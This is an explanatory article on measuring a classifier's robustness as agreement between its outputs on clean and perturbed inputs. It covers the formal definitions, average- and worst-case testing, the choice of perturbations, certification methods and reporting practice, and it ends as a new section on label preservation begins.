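# Measuring a classifier's robustness by whether its output stays the same when the input is perturbed

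## What it means to define robustness as agreement

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier typically reads the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, computes a probability for each class ("car", "airplane" and so on) and returns the class with the highest probability, called the predicted class or simply the output. Developers judge a classifier on a test set of inputs that were not used in training. Each test input has a label, which is the correct answer as recorded by a person or another trusted source. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the output matches the label.

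Inputs in use rarely look exactly like the test set, because cameras tilt, microphones hiss and people mistype words. Loosely speaking, a classifier is robust if it still works well despite such changes. One of the simplest ways to measure this is to run the classifier on an original test input, called the clean input, and on a slightly altered copy, then check whether the two outputs match. The change that produces the copy, such as added noise or a typing error, is called a perturbation. The agreement score is the share of these pairs on which the classifier gives the same output. A flip is a change of predicted class within a pair.

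Computing this score doesn't require knowing the correct answer. This makes the score easy to obtain, but it also causes most of its problems. For example, a classifier that labels a cat as a dog in both the original image and a blurred copy gets a perfect score on that pair.

### The formula

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the measure a formal definition for image classifiers, under the name "perturbation robustness":

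$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $D$ is the distribution that the test inputs come from, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of perturbations, each with a probability that should approximate its real-world frequency. The formula gives the probability that the classifier returns the same class before and after a random perturbation of a random input. A developer can estimate this from a finite test set by counting matches. If they make one noisy copy of each of 1,000 images and the two outputs match for 930 pairs, the agreement score is 0.93 and the flip rate, its complement, is 0.07. The condition inside the brackets doesn't use the label $y$, which is in the formula only because Hendrycks and Dietterich draw labelled examples from $D$.

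Replacing $f(x)$ on the right-hand side with $y$ gives the second measure in the same paper, "corruption robustness", which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to heavier damage such as fog, frost and strong blur. Corruption robustness is the classifier's accuracy on altered inputs, or perturbed accuracy, as opposed to its clean accuracy on the originals. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared a range of networks and found that the two measures track distinct concepts.

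### Three things to compare the output with

Researchers had been mixing these comparisons, and a third one, for years before that. Most of them were studying adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to make a classifier fail, and they did not agree on what counts as failure. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions out. Write $x'$ for the perturbed copy of $x$, and $c(x)$ for the correct answer on $x$. Every definition takes the output on the copy, $f(x')$, and compares it with something else:

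- Prediction change: the classifier fails if $f(x') \neq f(x)$, so the comparison is with its own clean output.
- Corrupted instance: it fails if $f(x') \neq c(x)$, where the comparison is with the correct answer for the clean input.
- Error region: it fails if $f(x') \neq c(x')$, where the comparison is with the correct answer for the perturbed copy itself.

The agreement score is the share of pairs without a prediction change.

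A single image can show how the definitions relate. Gourdeau (2023) points out in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains figures that could pass for either a 1 or a 7. Suppose a test image shows a 7 with a short top stroke, and the perturbation erases a few pixels. The result is usually still a 7, but occasionally the erasure removes most of the stroke and any reader would see a 1. The table lists six outcomes.

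| Output on the clean 7 | What the copy shows | Output on the copy | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | pass | pass | pass |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | fail | fail | fail |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | fail | pass | pass |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | pass | pass | fail |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | fail | fail | pass |

In the top two rows, all three definitions give the same result. The classifier is right about the clean image, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness, and the perturbation is label-preserving, meaning it leaves the correct answer unchanged (their term is "truth proximity"). So $f(x)$, $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ are all 7, and it makes no difference which of them the tester compares with $f(x')$. Initial correctness alone makes prediction change and corrupted instance equivalent, and label preservation alone makes corrupted instance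 and error region equivalent.

In the middle two rows, the clean output is wrong. A classifier that labels the 7 as a 1 on both the clean image and the perturbed copy passes the agreement test. If it labels the copy correctly, it fails. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object to prediction change because a trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction satisfies it. A program that returned "7" for every image would have an agreement score of 1 under any perturbation.

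The definitions coincide for each image the classifier gets right, but not for whole test sets, although *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) remarks that they coincide in natural settings such as image classification. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich used, the seven standard networks in their main comparison misclassified between 23.9% and 43.5% of the clean images. For those images, agreement does not show that the output is right. The gap between the definitions shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and it closes only if the model classifies every clean image correctly.

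In the bottom two rows, the perturbation has changed the correct answer, so an unchanged output is an error. Gourdeau gives an extreme example in which the input is a string of bits and the correct answer is whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any single bit changes the correct answer. Under the corrupted-instance definition, with one-bit changes allowed and all strings equally likely, a perfect classifier fails on every input, while a program that always answers "odd" fails on only half of them. Under prediction change, the perfect classifier gets an agreement score of 0 and the constant program gets 1. Only the error-region definition ranks the perfect classifier higher. Any competent tester would avoid one-bit changes here because they know the task, but the score does not include that knowledge.

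### Which labels each definition needs

The error-region definition gives the right verdict in every row of the table, but people use other definitions because this one requires the correct answer for every perturbed copy, and test sets come with answers only for the clean inputs. Wang and colleagues call the definition typically not measurable for this reason. Gourdeau, who prefers it for theoretical work, concedes that evaluating it requires the correct answers outside the original sample, for example from an expert who can label any new input.

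The corrupted-instance definition needs one label per clean input, which an ordinary test set already supplies, and the prediction-change definition needs no labels. The practical choice is therefore nearly always between these two. Neither uses labels for the perturbed inputs, so each relies on an assumption instead. Computing perturbed accuracy from the clean labels assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Treating an agreement score as evidence of correct behaviour assumes this too, and also that the clean outputs were right.

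Diochnos and colleagues define failure by the error region and allow that the other two comparisons may approximate it when the truth about the perturbed copy is unknown. On that view, an agreement score is an estimate of failure in their sense, and it is only as good as its assumptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead measure the stability of predictions as a property that matters in itself. Both positions are defensible, but they support different conclusions, so anyone who reports an agreement score should state which one they rely on.

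### Average case and worst case

So far the perturbation has been a random draw. There is another way to read all three definitions, in which a classifier fails on an input if any permitted perturbation makes it fail. Diochnos and colleagues state their definitions in this worst-case form, with "permitted" meaning every copy within some distance $r$ of the clean input. The failure probabilities are:

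| | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $\Pr_{x,\varepsilon}[f(\varepsilon(x)) \neq f(x)]$ | $\Pr_{x}[\exists\, x' \text{ within } r: f(x') \neq f(x)]$ |
| Corrupted instance | $\Pr_{x,\varepsilon}[f(\varepsilon(x)) \neq c(x)]$ | $\Pr_{x}[\exists\, x' \text{ within } r: f(x') \neq c(x)]$ |
| Error region | $\Pr_{x,\varepsilon}[f(\varepsilon(x)) \neq c(\varepsilon(x))]$ | $\Pr_{x}[\exists\, x' \text{ within } r: f(x') \neq c(x')]$ |

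The agreement score is one minus the top left entry.

The same model can score high in one column and low in the other. Suppose that exactly one in every 1,000 permitted perturbations of each image causes a flip, and that all of them are equally likely. The average-case agreement is 0.999, but the worst-case agreement is zero because every image has a perturbation that flips it. A tester who tried 100 random perturbations of an image would miss the flip about nine times in ten. Testers need a deliberate search to find the worst case and a proof to rule it out. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), a standard from two international standards bodies, covers formal methods, the mathematical techniques for such proofs. An attempt can end with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

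Average robustness is sometimes a better measure than worst-case robustness. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies disease from medical images, where the equipment in different hospitals adds random noise. One network withstands every perturbation on 80% of the test images, but noise often fools it on the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, but withstands every perturbation on far fewer images. If noise fools the first network half the time on those 20% of images, it misdiagnoses 10% of cases because of noise, twice the second network's 5%, despite its better worst-case result. The average is the relevant figure when perturbations come from sensors and weather, but it provides little assurance when someone is trying to defeat the classifier.

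Worst-case robustness is sometimes reported as the average amount an attacker must change an input before the classifier fails. This distance also depends on the definition of failure, and Diochnos and colleagues calculated by how much in a simple setting. The correct answer is "yes" if an input has all of a certain list of features and "no" otherwise, and a learning algorithm tries to recover the list from examples. Under prediction change, the distance is about half the length of the learned list. Under the error-region definition, it is about half the length of the learned list or the true list, whichever is shorter. If the algorithm has learned a list of 40 features when the true list has only 4, an attacker must change about 20 features to alter the output but only about 2 to make the output wrong. The learned rule looks very robust under prediction change because it answers "no" to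 almost every input. According to Diochnos and colleagues, FIND-S, a standard textbook algorithm, produces overlong lists of this kind for a large set of true rules.

### Where the measure came from

Comparing a model's output on a perturbed input with its output on the original became popular through work on adversarial examples. Attacks on classifiers go back at least to 2005, but interest grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed pairs of images that people could not tell apart but classifiers put in different classes. In one pair, which Gourdeau reproduces, a classifier labels a school bus as an ostrich after a small perturbation. Biggio and colleagues observed the same phenomenon independently. People could see that something was wrong without knowing the correct label, since two images that look identical should get the same answer. Many later papers, as Mahloujifar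 and colleagues note, check the output on the adversarial example only against the model's own earlier output and ignore the correct answer.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also checked whether the output stays the same, but they used common perturbations such as slight noise, motion blur, brightness changes and small tilts of the viewpoint. These are the same for every classifier, whereas an attacker tailors distortions to one. They also measured the average case instead of the worst case. Their benchmark, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences of gradually changing images and measures how often the predicted class changes within a sequence.

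Software engineers developed much the same idea to solve a different problem. Testing a program normally means comparing its output with a known correct result, but for some programs nobody has one. A standard example is a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 37.4 degrees to twelve decimal places, but does know that it must equal the sine of 142.6 degrees, so running the program on both and comparing the results can expose a bug. In this method, called metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation that must hold between outputs without knowing what any single output should be. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, lists metamorphic testing among the approaches that work without data annotations.

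The relation need not be equality. Among the draft's examples for text classifiers, swapping neighbouring letters or adding a random web address to the end of a social media post should leave the output unchanged. For a system that judges whether a text is favourable, however, adding a positive phrase should raise the system's confidence in "positive", or at least not lower it by more than a set amount. An agreement score covers only relations in which the output should stay the same. A classifier that ignored its input would pass all of those checks, but it could not show the expected rise in confidence. Tests that require the output to change are therefore a useful complement to agreement, and they need no labels either.

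### Why people choose agreement

Agreement is usually chosen because it needs no labels, but this advantage is smaller than it first appears. If a developer has a labelled test set and is confident that the perturbation preserves labels, the clean labels also apply to the perturbed copies, so measuring accuracy on them requires no further labelling. Agreement saves money on unlabelled data, such as the inputs a model receives once it is in service. It also needs no access to the model's internals, since a tester only compares the classifier's outputs on the original and perturbed inputs.

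The stronger reason to measure agreement is that erratic outputs can be a fault in themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that they undermine users' trust. They add that erratic predictions can misdirect or destabilise procedures that adjust an image step by step while consulting the classifier, for instance to explain its decision. In medicine, two scans of the same patient are never identical, as the 2023 ISO/IEC standard observes, because the patient moves a little or the lighting changes. If the classifier gives the two scans different diagnoses, at least one diagnosis is wrong, and we can know this without a label.

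When an input and its perturbed version have the same correct answer, a classifier that gives them different outputs must be wrong on at least one. Matching outputs don't show that the classifier is right, since it may be wrong on both.

Companies also use this measure for language models. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) perturbs a sample of inputs (five records by default) with typing errors, changes of letter case and paraphrases, then compares the model's responses with its original ones. The documentation contradicts itself about how to read the score. The formula divides the number of perturbations that changed the response by the total number, so 0 is the best possible result, but the accompanying text describes a score close to 1.0 as robust. Interpreting a "robustness" score of this kind therefore requires knowing whether it counts unchanged or changed responses.

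### How standards define robustness

Official standards mostly reserve "robustness" for a system's ability to stay correct. ISO/IEC 25059, a 2023 standard on the quality of AI systems, treats robustness as part of reliability and defines it as the degree to which a system can maintain its level of performance under all circumstances. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods uses nearly the same wording and explains that "performance" corresponds to functional correctness in ISO/IEC 25059, a measure of how well the system turns its inputs into outputs.

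These documents call unchanging output "stability". The 2023 standard on formal methods defines it as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change, and lists it as one of several properties that bear on robustness. The standard also connects stability to correctness, which an agreement score alone does not measure. Its example of a robustness requirement starts from an image that the network has correctly classified as a car, and the network must also classify every rotation of that image within 5 degrees as a car. ISO/IEC says that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output, and recommends it for domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout.

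The draft on statistical methods distinguishes two kinds of evidence. A developer can measure performance with and without the perturbation and report the drop, or test the response to the perturbation directly and report the percentage of test cases that fail. An agreement score is the second kind, and it gives evidence about stability. To claim robustness as ISO/IEC 25059 defines it, a developer would also have to show that the stable outputs are correct.

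These texts may still change. The draft on statistical methods dates from December 2025 and was then open to comment. ISO/IEC 25059 is also under revision. CEN's *Software engineering* (2025), the European version of the draft second edition, keeps robustness in its model of product quality. The consultation on it closed in March 2026, and the listing gives July 2027 as the publication date.

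## Choosing the type and strength of perturbation

An agreement score depends on the perturbations as much as on the classifier. *ACTS* (2026), a benchmark for programs that identify which cipher encrypted a file, illustrates this. The classifiers it compares include a crude rule based only on file size and two standard statistical methods that learn from the file's contents, a random forest and a logistic regression. The table gives their flip rates in percent.

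| Perturbation | File-size rule | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one random byte | 0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Change ten random bytes | 0 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Invert 16 bytes | 0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Put 16 zero bytes at the start | 0 | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| Put 16 zero bytes at the end | 0 | 71.4 | 44.8 |
| Manipulate the file size | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The random forest's agreement score averages 0.94 over the first three rows and 0.67 over the first five. The file-size rule scores a perfect 1 on the same five rows because it doesn't use the file's contents, although it is much less accurate than the random forest. The last perturbation flips every output of every classifier, so it can't distinguish between them.

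Each of these numbers describes the random forest's robustness only under a particular set of perturbations. A tester therefore has to decide which perturbations to apply, how strong to make them and how to weight them. The tester also has to decide whether to sample perturbations at random, search for the most damaging ones or use a proof to cover a whole range of them.

### Starting from the changes that occur in use

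The natural first step is to list what happens to inputs before they reach the classifier. For photographs, Hendrycks and Dietterich linked most of their perturbations to a physical cause. For example, electronic noise appears in low light, fast camera movement causes motion blur, and brightness varies with the time of day.

A medical chatbot needs different perturbations from those in a generic test. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested four small language models on three tasks, using two changes that members of the public might introduce. One replaced medical terms with everyday words. The other put a false health claim before the question, along with a note that the evidence did not support it. Everyday wording lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but the false claim lowered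 it by 7.2. Depending on the task, the false claim flipped between 15% and 38% of Mistral-7B's answers and between 5% and 11% of Llama 3.1-8B's. A generic test with typing errors would not have revealed this weakness, though these figures are rough estimates because each task had only 100 questions.

Each candidate perturbation also has to be label-preserving, which needs its own check.

### Auditing each perturbation

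After making the list, the tester should measure what each perturbation does. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, did this for six mild image changes. They call each one an operator, meaning one type of perturbation at a fixed setting, such as a 2-degree rotation. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles), STL-10 (larger photographs of similar objects), Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) and OCTMNIST (retinal scans). The classifiers were four standard networks pretrained on ImageNet, with a new final layer for each dataset.

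Each cell below gives the average pixel distance between the clean and perturbed images, followed by the flip rate. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Rotation by 2 degrees | Brightness up 10% | Slight random noise | Contrast up 10% | Slight blur | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.2 / 9.8% | 19.1 / 2.8% | 2.6 / 6.1% | 7.6 / 2.5% | 5.5 / 9.1% | 9.3 / 21.7% |
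| STL-10 | 39.0 / 3.6% | 18.0 / 0.9% | 2.6 / 1.8% | 7.7 / 0.7% | 5.3 / 2.2% | 8.5 / 5.1% |
| Intel-Scene | 50.9 / 5.2% | 18.1 / 1.2% | 2.6 / 2.0% | 8.0 / 1.1% | 7.6 / 2.5% | 7.5 / 3.2% |
| OCTMNIST | 0.0 / 0.0% | 8.3 / 3.7% | 2.6 / 21.9% | 5.4 / 3.6% | 6.1 / 14.9% | 0.6 / 2.3% |

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how difficult a perturbation is for a classifier. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images about half as far as brightening did, but it flipped nearly eight times as many predictions. A plausible reason is that brightening shifts all pixels in the same direction and leaves shapes and textures in place, while compression discards fine detail. Difficulty also varied between datasets. Noise moved images by a distance of 2.6 on every dataset, yet the flip rate ranged from 1.8% to 21.9%. A tester who set every operator to the same pixel distance to make the test fair would still get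 a mixture of easy and hard changes.

The visible damage a perturbation does to an image is also a poor guide to how much it will change the output. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, studied programs that score how well a caption fits a picture. Moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right shifted the scores by about 7–9%, considerably more than blurring did, even though only the blur removed detail.

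The audit also found that the 2-degree rotation left every OCTMNIST image unchanged, so including it could only raise the score. The cause is probably the low resolution. These scans are 28 pixels wide, and Kalita and Singh rotated them by moving each pixel to the nearest position on the grid. At that size, a 2-degree turn shifts even the corner pixels by slightly less than half a pixel along each axis, so every pixel rounds back to where it started.

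The choice of perturbations can change which dataset a classifier appears more stable on. Averaging all six operators gives an agreement score of 0.923 on OCTMNIST and 0.913 on CIFAR-10, so the networks look slightly more stable on retinal scans. Without the rotation, the scores are 0.907 and 0.916, and the order reverses, which a tester could not have seen from the six-operator average alone.

### How many perturbations, and in what mixture

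Testing with a single operator takes less computation, but it can give a misleading ranking. Kalita and Singh ranked their combinations of network and dataset using all six operators, then repeated the ranking with fewer. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On average, tau was 0.44 for one operator, 0.68 for three and 0.88 for five. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.44 means that the two rankings order 28% of pairs differently.

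Some of the similarity between these rankings is automatic, because the full ranking includes the operators in each subset. Kalita and Singh also ranked by a consistency score that gives equal weight to prediction agreement and to how little the model's confidence changes, so the figures for prediction agreement alone could differ. Still, a ranking that depends on one operator is weak evidence about any other. Each additional operator requires one more run per input, so testing 1,000 images with six operators takes 7,000 runs, including the clean ones.

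The agreement score also depends on how the operators are weighted, even when the networks and flip rates stay the same. On CIFAR-10, weighting the six operators equally gives a score of 0.91. If the classifier serves a photo-sharing site where JPEG compression accounts for half of all changes and the other five operators share the rest equally, the score falls to 0.86. For a fixed camera whose images change only in brightness and contrast, in equal parts, it rises to 0.97.

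Giving equal weight to each type of perturbation when averaging robustness scores is usually arbitrary. A tester who knows roughly how often each type occurs should weight the scores by those frequencies. Otherwise, the separate scores are more informative than any average.

Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted for unequal difficulty in another way, by dividing each network's flip probability by that of AlexNet, an older network, on the same perturbation and then averaging the ratios. They call this ratio the "Flip Rate", so their published values are not flip rates in the ordinary sense. A reference model adjusts for difficulty better than pixel distance does, and it stops the hardest perturbations from dominating a comparison between models. However, the ratios don't show how often outputs will change. ResNet-50, a more recent network, has similar ratios for brightness and shot noise, 0.62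 and 0.58, but its flip probabilities are about 3% and 17%.

### Typing errors, formatting and paraphrase

Text perturbations differ just as much. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) perturbed the questions in six multiple-choice tests and reported results by type of change. Word-level changes include typos and extra or missing spaces. Padding, a formatting change, puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the tested models lost under the most damaging perturbation of each type, averaged over the six tests.

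| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

These drops in accuracy set a minimum for the flip rate. An answer has to change to go from right to wrong, so a model that loses 9 points must have changed at least 9% of its answers. The flip rate may be much higher, because some answers also change from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another. Llama's 0.0 drop under paraphrase therefore doesn't show that its answers stayed the same.

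Reporting results for each perturbation separately shows differences that an average would hide. Padding hurt Llama 3.1 8B badly and barely affected GPT-5, while paraphrasing did the opposite. In 63% of cases, a single perturbation changed the models' ranking.

How a perturbation is produced can also affect its difficulty. Romanou and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write the paraphrases, and they note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Paraphrases written by people could be harder, so this table is not good evidence that paraphrasing is harmless.

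The same type of perturbation can change a classifier's output far more often on some inputs than on others. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a text is safe, on natural paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its label on 0.25% of the texts it had confidently rated safe, 83% of those it had rated ambiguous, and 50% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. A test set of mostly harmless texts would therefore produce a high agreement score, so a tester needs to describe the inputs as well as the perturbations.

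Changing the layout of a question also causes flips. In *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), language models labeled texts under three changes: reordered answer options, a rearranged prompt and a question with its logic reversed. Flip rates for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ranged from 10.5% to 25.4%. A model about 50 times larger was more stable, but its flip rate still averaged above 5%.

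### Plotting agreement against strength

A score at one strength is a single point on a curve. The curve starts at 1 when the perturbation has zero strength, provided the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, and it normally falls as the perturbation grows. How quickly it falls differs between models, so their curves can cross. Here is an invented example for two text classifiers:

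| Typing errors per 100 words | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score, model A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Agreement score, model B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Neither model is more robust to typing errors in general. A tester who tried only two errors per 100 words would prefer model A, but model B is more stable if the users type on phones and make five or more.

To plot such a curve, the tester needs a setting that increases the strength gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave each of their image corruptions five levels of severity. For text, *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses a corruption probability. Every token (a short piece of text that the model processes as a unit) containing a letter is eligible for a typing error, and a higher probability produces more errors on average. The errors affect only the wording of the problem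 and leave the instructions about the answer format intact. Otherwise, a flip might result only from errors in those instructions.

One or two points are not enough to predict the rest of the curve. For the random forest in *ACTS*, changing ten bytes instead of one only doubled the flip rate, from 4.3% to 8.6%. This is partly because some predictions are much closer to flipping than others. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French questions with low- and high-intensity perturbations. At both intensities, correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the model had given its top two options similar probabilities. A weak perturbation mostly flips these near-ties, and a stronger one may have to overcome larger gaps to flip more predictions. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on how many near-ties the test set contains.

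Model rankings can stay the same as the perturbation gets stronger. When Kalita and Singh damaged CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity, their four networks ranked in the same order by mean consistency score at every level. They call this a weak test because it involved only four models.

The curve should cover the strengths that occur in use and go somewhat beyond them, but it needn't extend indefinitely, because keeping the same output is no longer desirable once an image is too noisy for people to recognise.

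Published flip figures don't always describe points on such a curve. For eight of the ten perturbation types in ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each frame with the previous one rather than with the clean image. Suppose a sequence of 31 frames gradually rotates a cat, and the classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" halfway through and never switches back. The output changes once in 30 steps, so the flip probability is about 3%, but half of the rotated frames disagree with the clean image. Comparing neighbouring frames measures how erratically the output changes, and the flip probability can be low even when many frames are classified differently from the clean image.

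### Sampling, searching and proving

The tester also has to choose how to pick perturbations from the permitted range. Random sampling estimates the average rate at which perturbations change the output. If 300 independent random perturbations of an image all leave the output unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such perturbations would change it.

A search can find the rare perturbations that random draws miss. Projected gradient descent, a standard search method, calculates which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, takes a step in that direction, brings the image back within the permitted limit if the step exceeded it, and repeats. Kalita and Singh ran such a search on four CIFAR-10 networks, allowing each pixel to change by at most 4/255 (about 1.6%) of its range. The search changed the prediction in 98% of cases. Under the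 six mild operators, the same networks each had a mean consistency score between 0.956 and 0.977.

If a search finds a perturbation that changes the classifier's output, anyone can check it. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because the search may have been poor. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined two training methods that require little computation and had seemed to make classifiers resistant to attack. They found that the methods hindered the search without making the classifiers robust. Their results also depended heavily on the search settings. A report that an attack failed should therefore state those settings and preferably include several different attacks.

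#### The case of Adversarial Logit Pairing

Adversarial Logit Pairing, a related method, shows why sampled and searched results aren't interchangeable. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed it in 2018 as a defence against adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the method trains a network to give similar logits, the raw scores for each class, to an image and its adversarial copy.

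In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, perturbing images so that it would assign them to wrong classes the attackers had chosen. The method was meant to withstand this kind of attack, but the network classified only 0.6% of the images correctly. Mosbach and colleagues found that the method may provide some robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

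Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the method anyway, on common perturbations. A network fine-tuned with it had a 41% lower average flip probability on Tiny ImageNet-P, the small-image version of their benchmark. The improvement extended to noise, blur, weather and digital distortions, even though the training used only adversarial changes.

These results are consistent. A developer worried about camera shake and poor light has reason to consider the method, but one who expects attackers has very little. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported only that the network was "41% more robust", a reader could easily have assumed that it also resisted attacks. Anyone who dismissed the method because Engstrom and colleagues broke it would have missed a substantial gain in stability under everyday perturbations.

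#### What a proof covers

Certification provides a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on trial and error. One approach, local robustness verification, starts from a single input and a region around it, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1%. A common technique calculates the range of values each unit in the network's first layer could take across the region, then uses those ranges to bound the values in the next layer, and so on up to the final scores. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is higher than the upper bound on every other class's score, no image in the region can change the prediction. The calculated ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, so the technique can fail to prove that a prediction stays the same even when it does. Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, but large networks can produce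 too many cases to check.

There is also a shortcut that uses the margin, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for its first and second choice of class. Suppose we know a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the vector of raw scores by more than $Ld$. If $\gamma$ is the margin, then no perturbation smaller than

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can flip the output. With a margin of 3 and $L = 2$, the safe distance is about 1.06. The difficulty is finding a value of $L$ that is small enough to be useful, since a cautious estimate makes the safe distance tiny.

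Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into a practical method in 2019, avoids analysing the network's internals. It builds a new classifier $g$ from the original one $f$. To classify an image, $g$ adds random noise to it many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most common output. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $f$ returns the winning class with probability at least $p > 1/2$, then the output of $g$ is constant within a distance

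$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. The tester has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester can set in advance. It also applies only to $g$. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original has no guarantee about the deployed one.

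The certified region may also be too small to include mild changes to an image. In the audit by Kalita and Singh, every operator that changed the images moved them by a pixel distance of 0.6 or more on average, and brightening by 10% moved them by 8 to 19. A certified radius of 0.58 at the same image size would exclude most of these changes. A proof for small pixel distances is valuable against some attacks, but it may not cover an ordinary change in lighting, such as a cloud passing over the sun.

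Kalita and Singh propose a certificate that covers named operators instead of a region. They apply the operators to 1,000 unlabelled images and measure how far each image's raw scores move. They use these measurements to compute a threshold, and certify a new image if its margin exceeds it. At the 5% setting, the chance that an image is certified and its predicted label then changes under one of the operators is at most 5%, provided the new images come from the same source as the first 1,000. In 84 test runs, the highest observed rate of such failures was 0.3%. The drawback is that the rule can leave most images uncertified. It certified 63.5% of STL-10 images for one family of networks, but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for another.

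Like the agreement score, all of these certificates cover only whether the output stays the same. The classifier was correct on 98.9% of the images that Kalita and Singh certified at the 5% setting and on 82.6% of the rest. Certified predictions were thus much more reliable than average, but about 1 in 90 was still wrong.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting perturbations

The following steps avoid most of the problems above. Testers should complete the first step before they see any scores, so they aren't tempted to keep the perturbations that make a model look good.

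1. **List the changes that occur in use.** Estimate how often each one happens and how strong it usually is. If attackers are a concern, plan a search as well, because random samples won't represent them.
2. **Audit each operator on a small sample.** Look at some perturbed copies, count how many are identical to the clean input, and record the flip rate on a reference model. Remove or strengthen any operator that leaves the inputs unchanged. An operator that does change the inputs but flips no outputs should stay in, since that is a genuine result.
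3. **Report each operator separately.** Give its exact setting and its agreement score. If a single figure is necessary, add an average and state the weights.
4. **Plot the score against strength.** Use several strengths and mark the range expected in service. State whether the perturbations came from random samples or a search, and report any certified region separately.
5. **Publish the perturbation set.** Include the code, the settings and the random seeds, which allow others to reproduce the same random choices.

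Tran (2026), in *perturber*, points out that researchers often write their own versions of the same text perturbation, and that small differences between these versions make their results hard to compare. His software library offers 68 named perturbations with fixed definitions. The rule-based ones produce the same output each time if the text, settings and seed are the same. A tester who combines several perturbations also has to record their order. For example, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining the words gives "HelloWorld", but joining them first gives "Helloworld". A language model may paraphrase a text differently on each run even with identical settings, so a tester who uses one should publish the paraphrases.

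## Checking that the correct answer stays the same

An agreement score is a fair measure only if the perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the correct answer changes for some perturbed copies, the score counts switching to the new answer as a failure and repeating the outdated one as a success. Testers often assume label preservation without checking, since they chose agreement to avoid labelling. Checking requires human labels, but only on a sample.

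### A changed digit and an added negation

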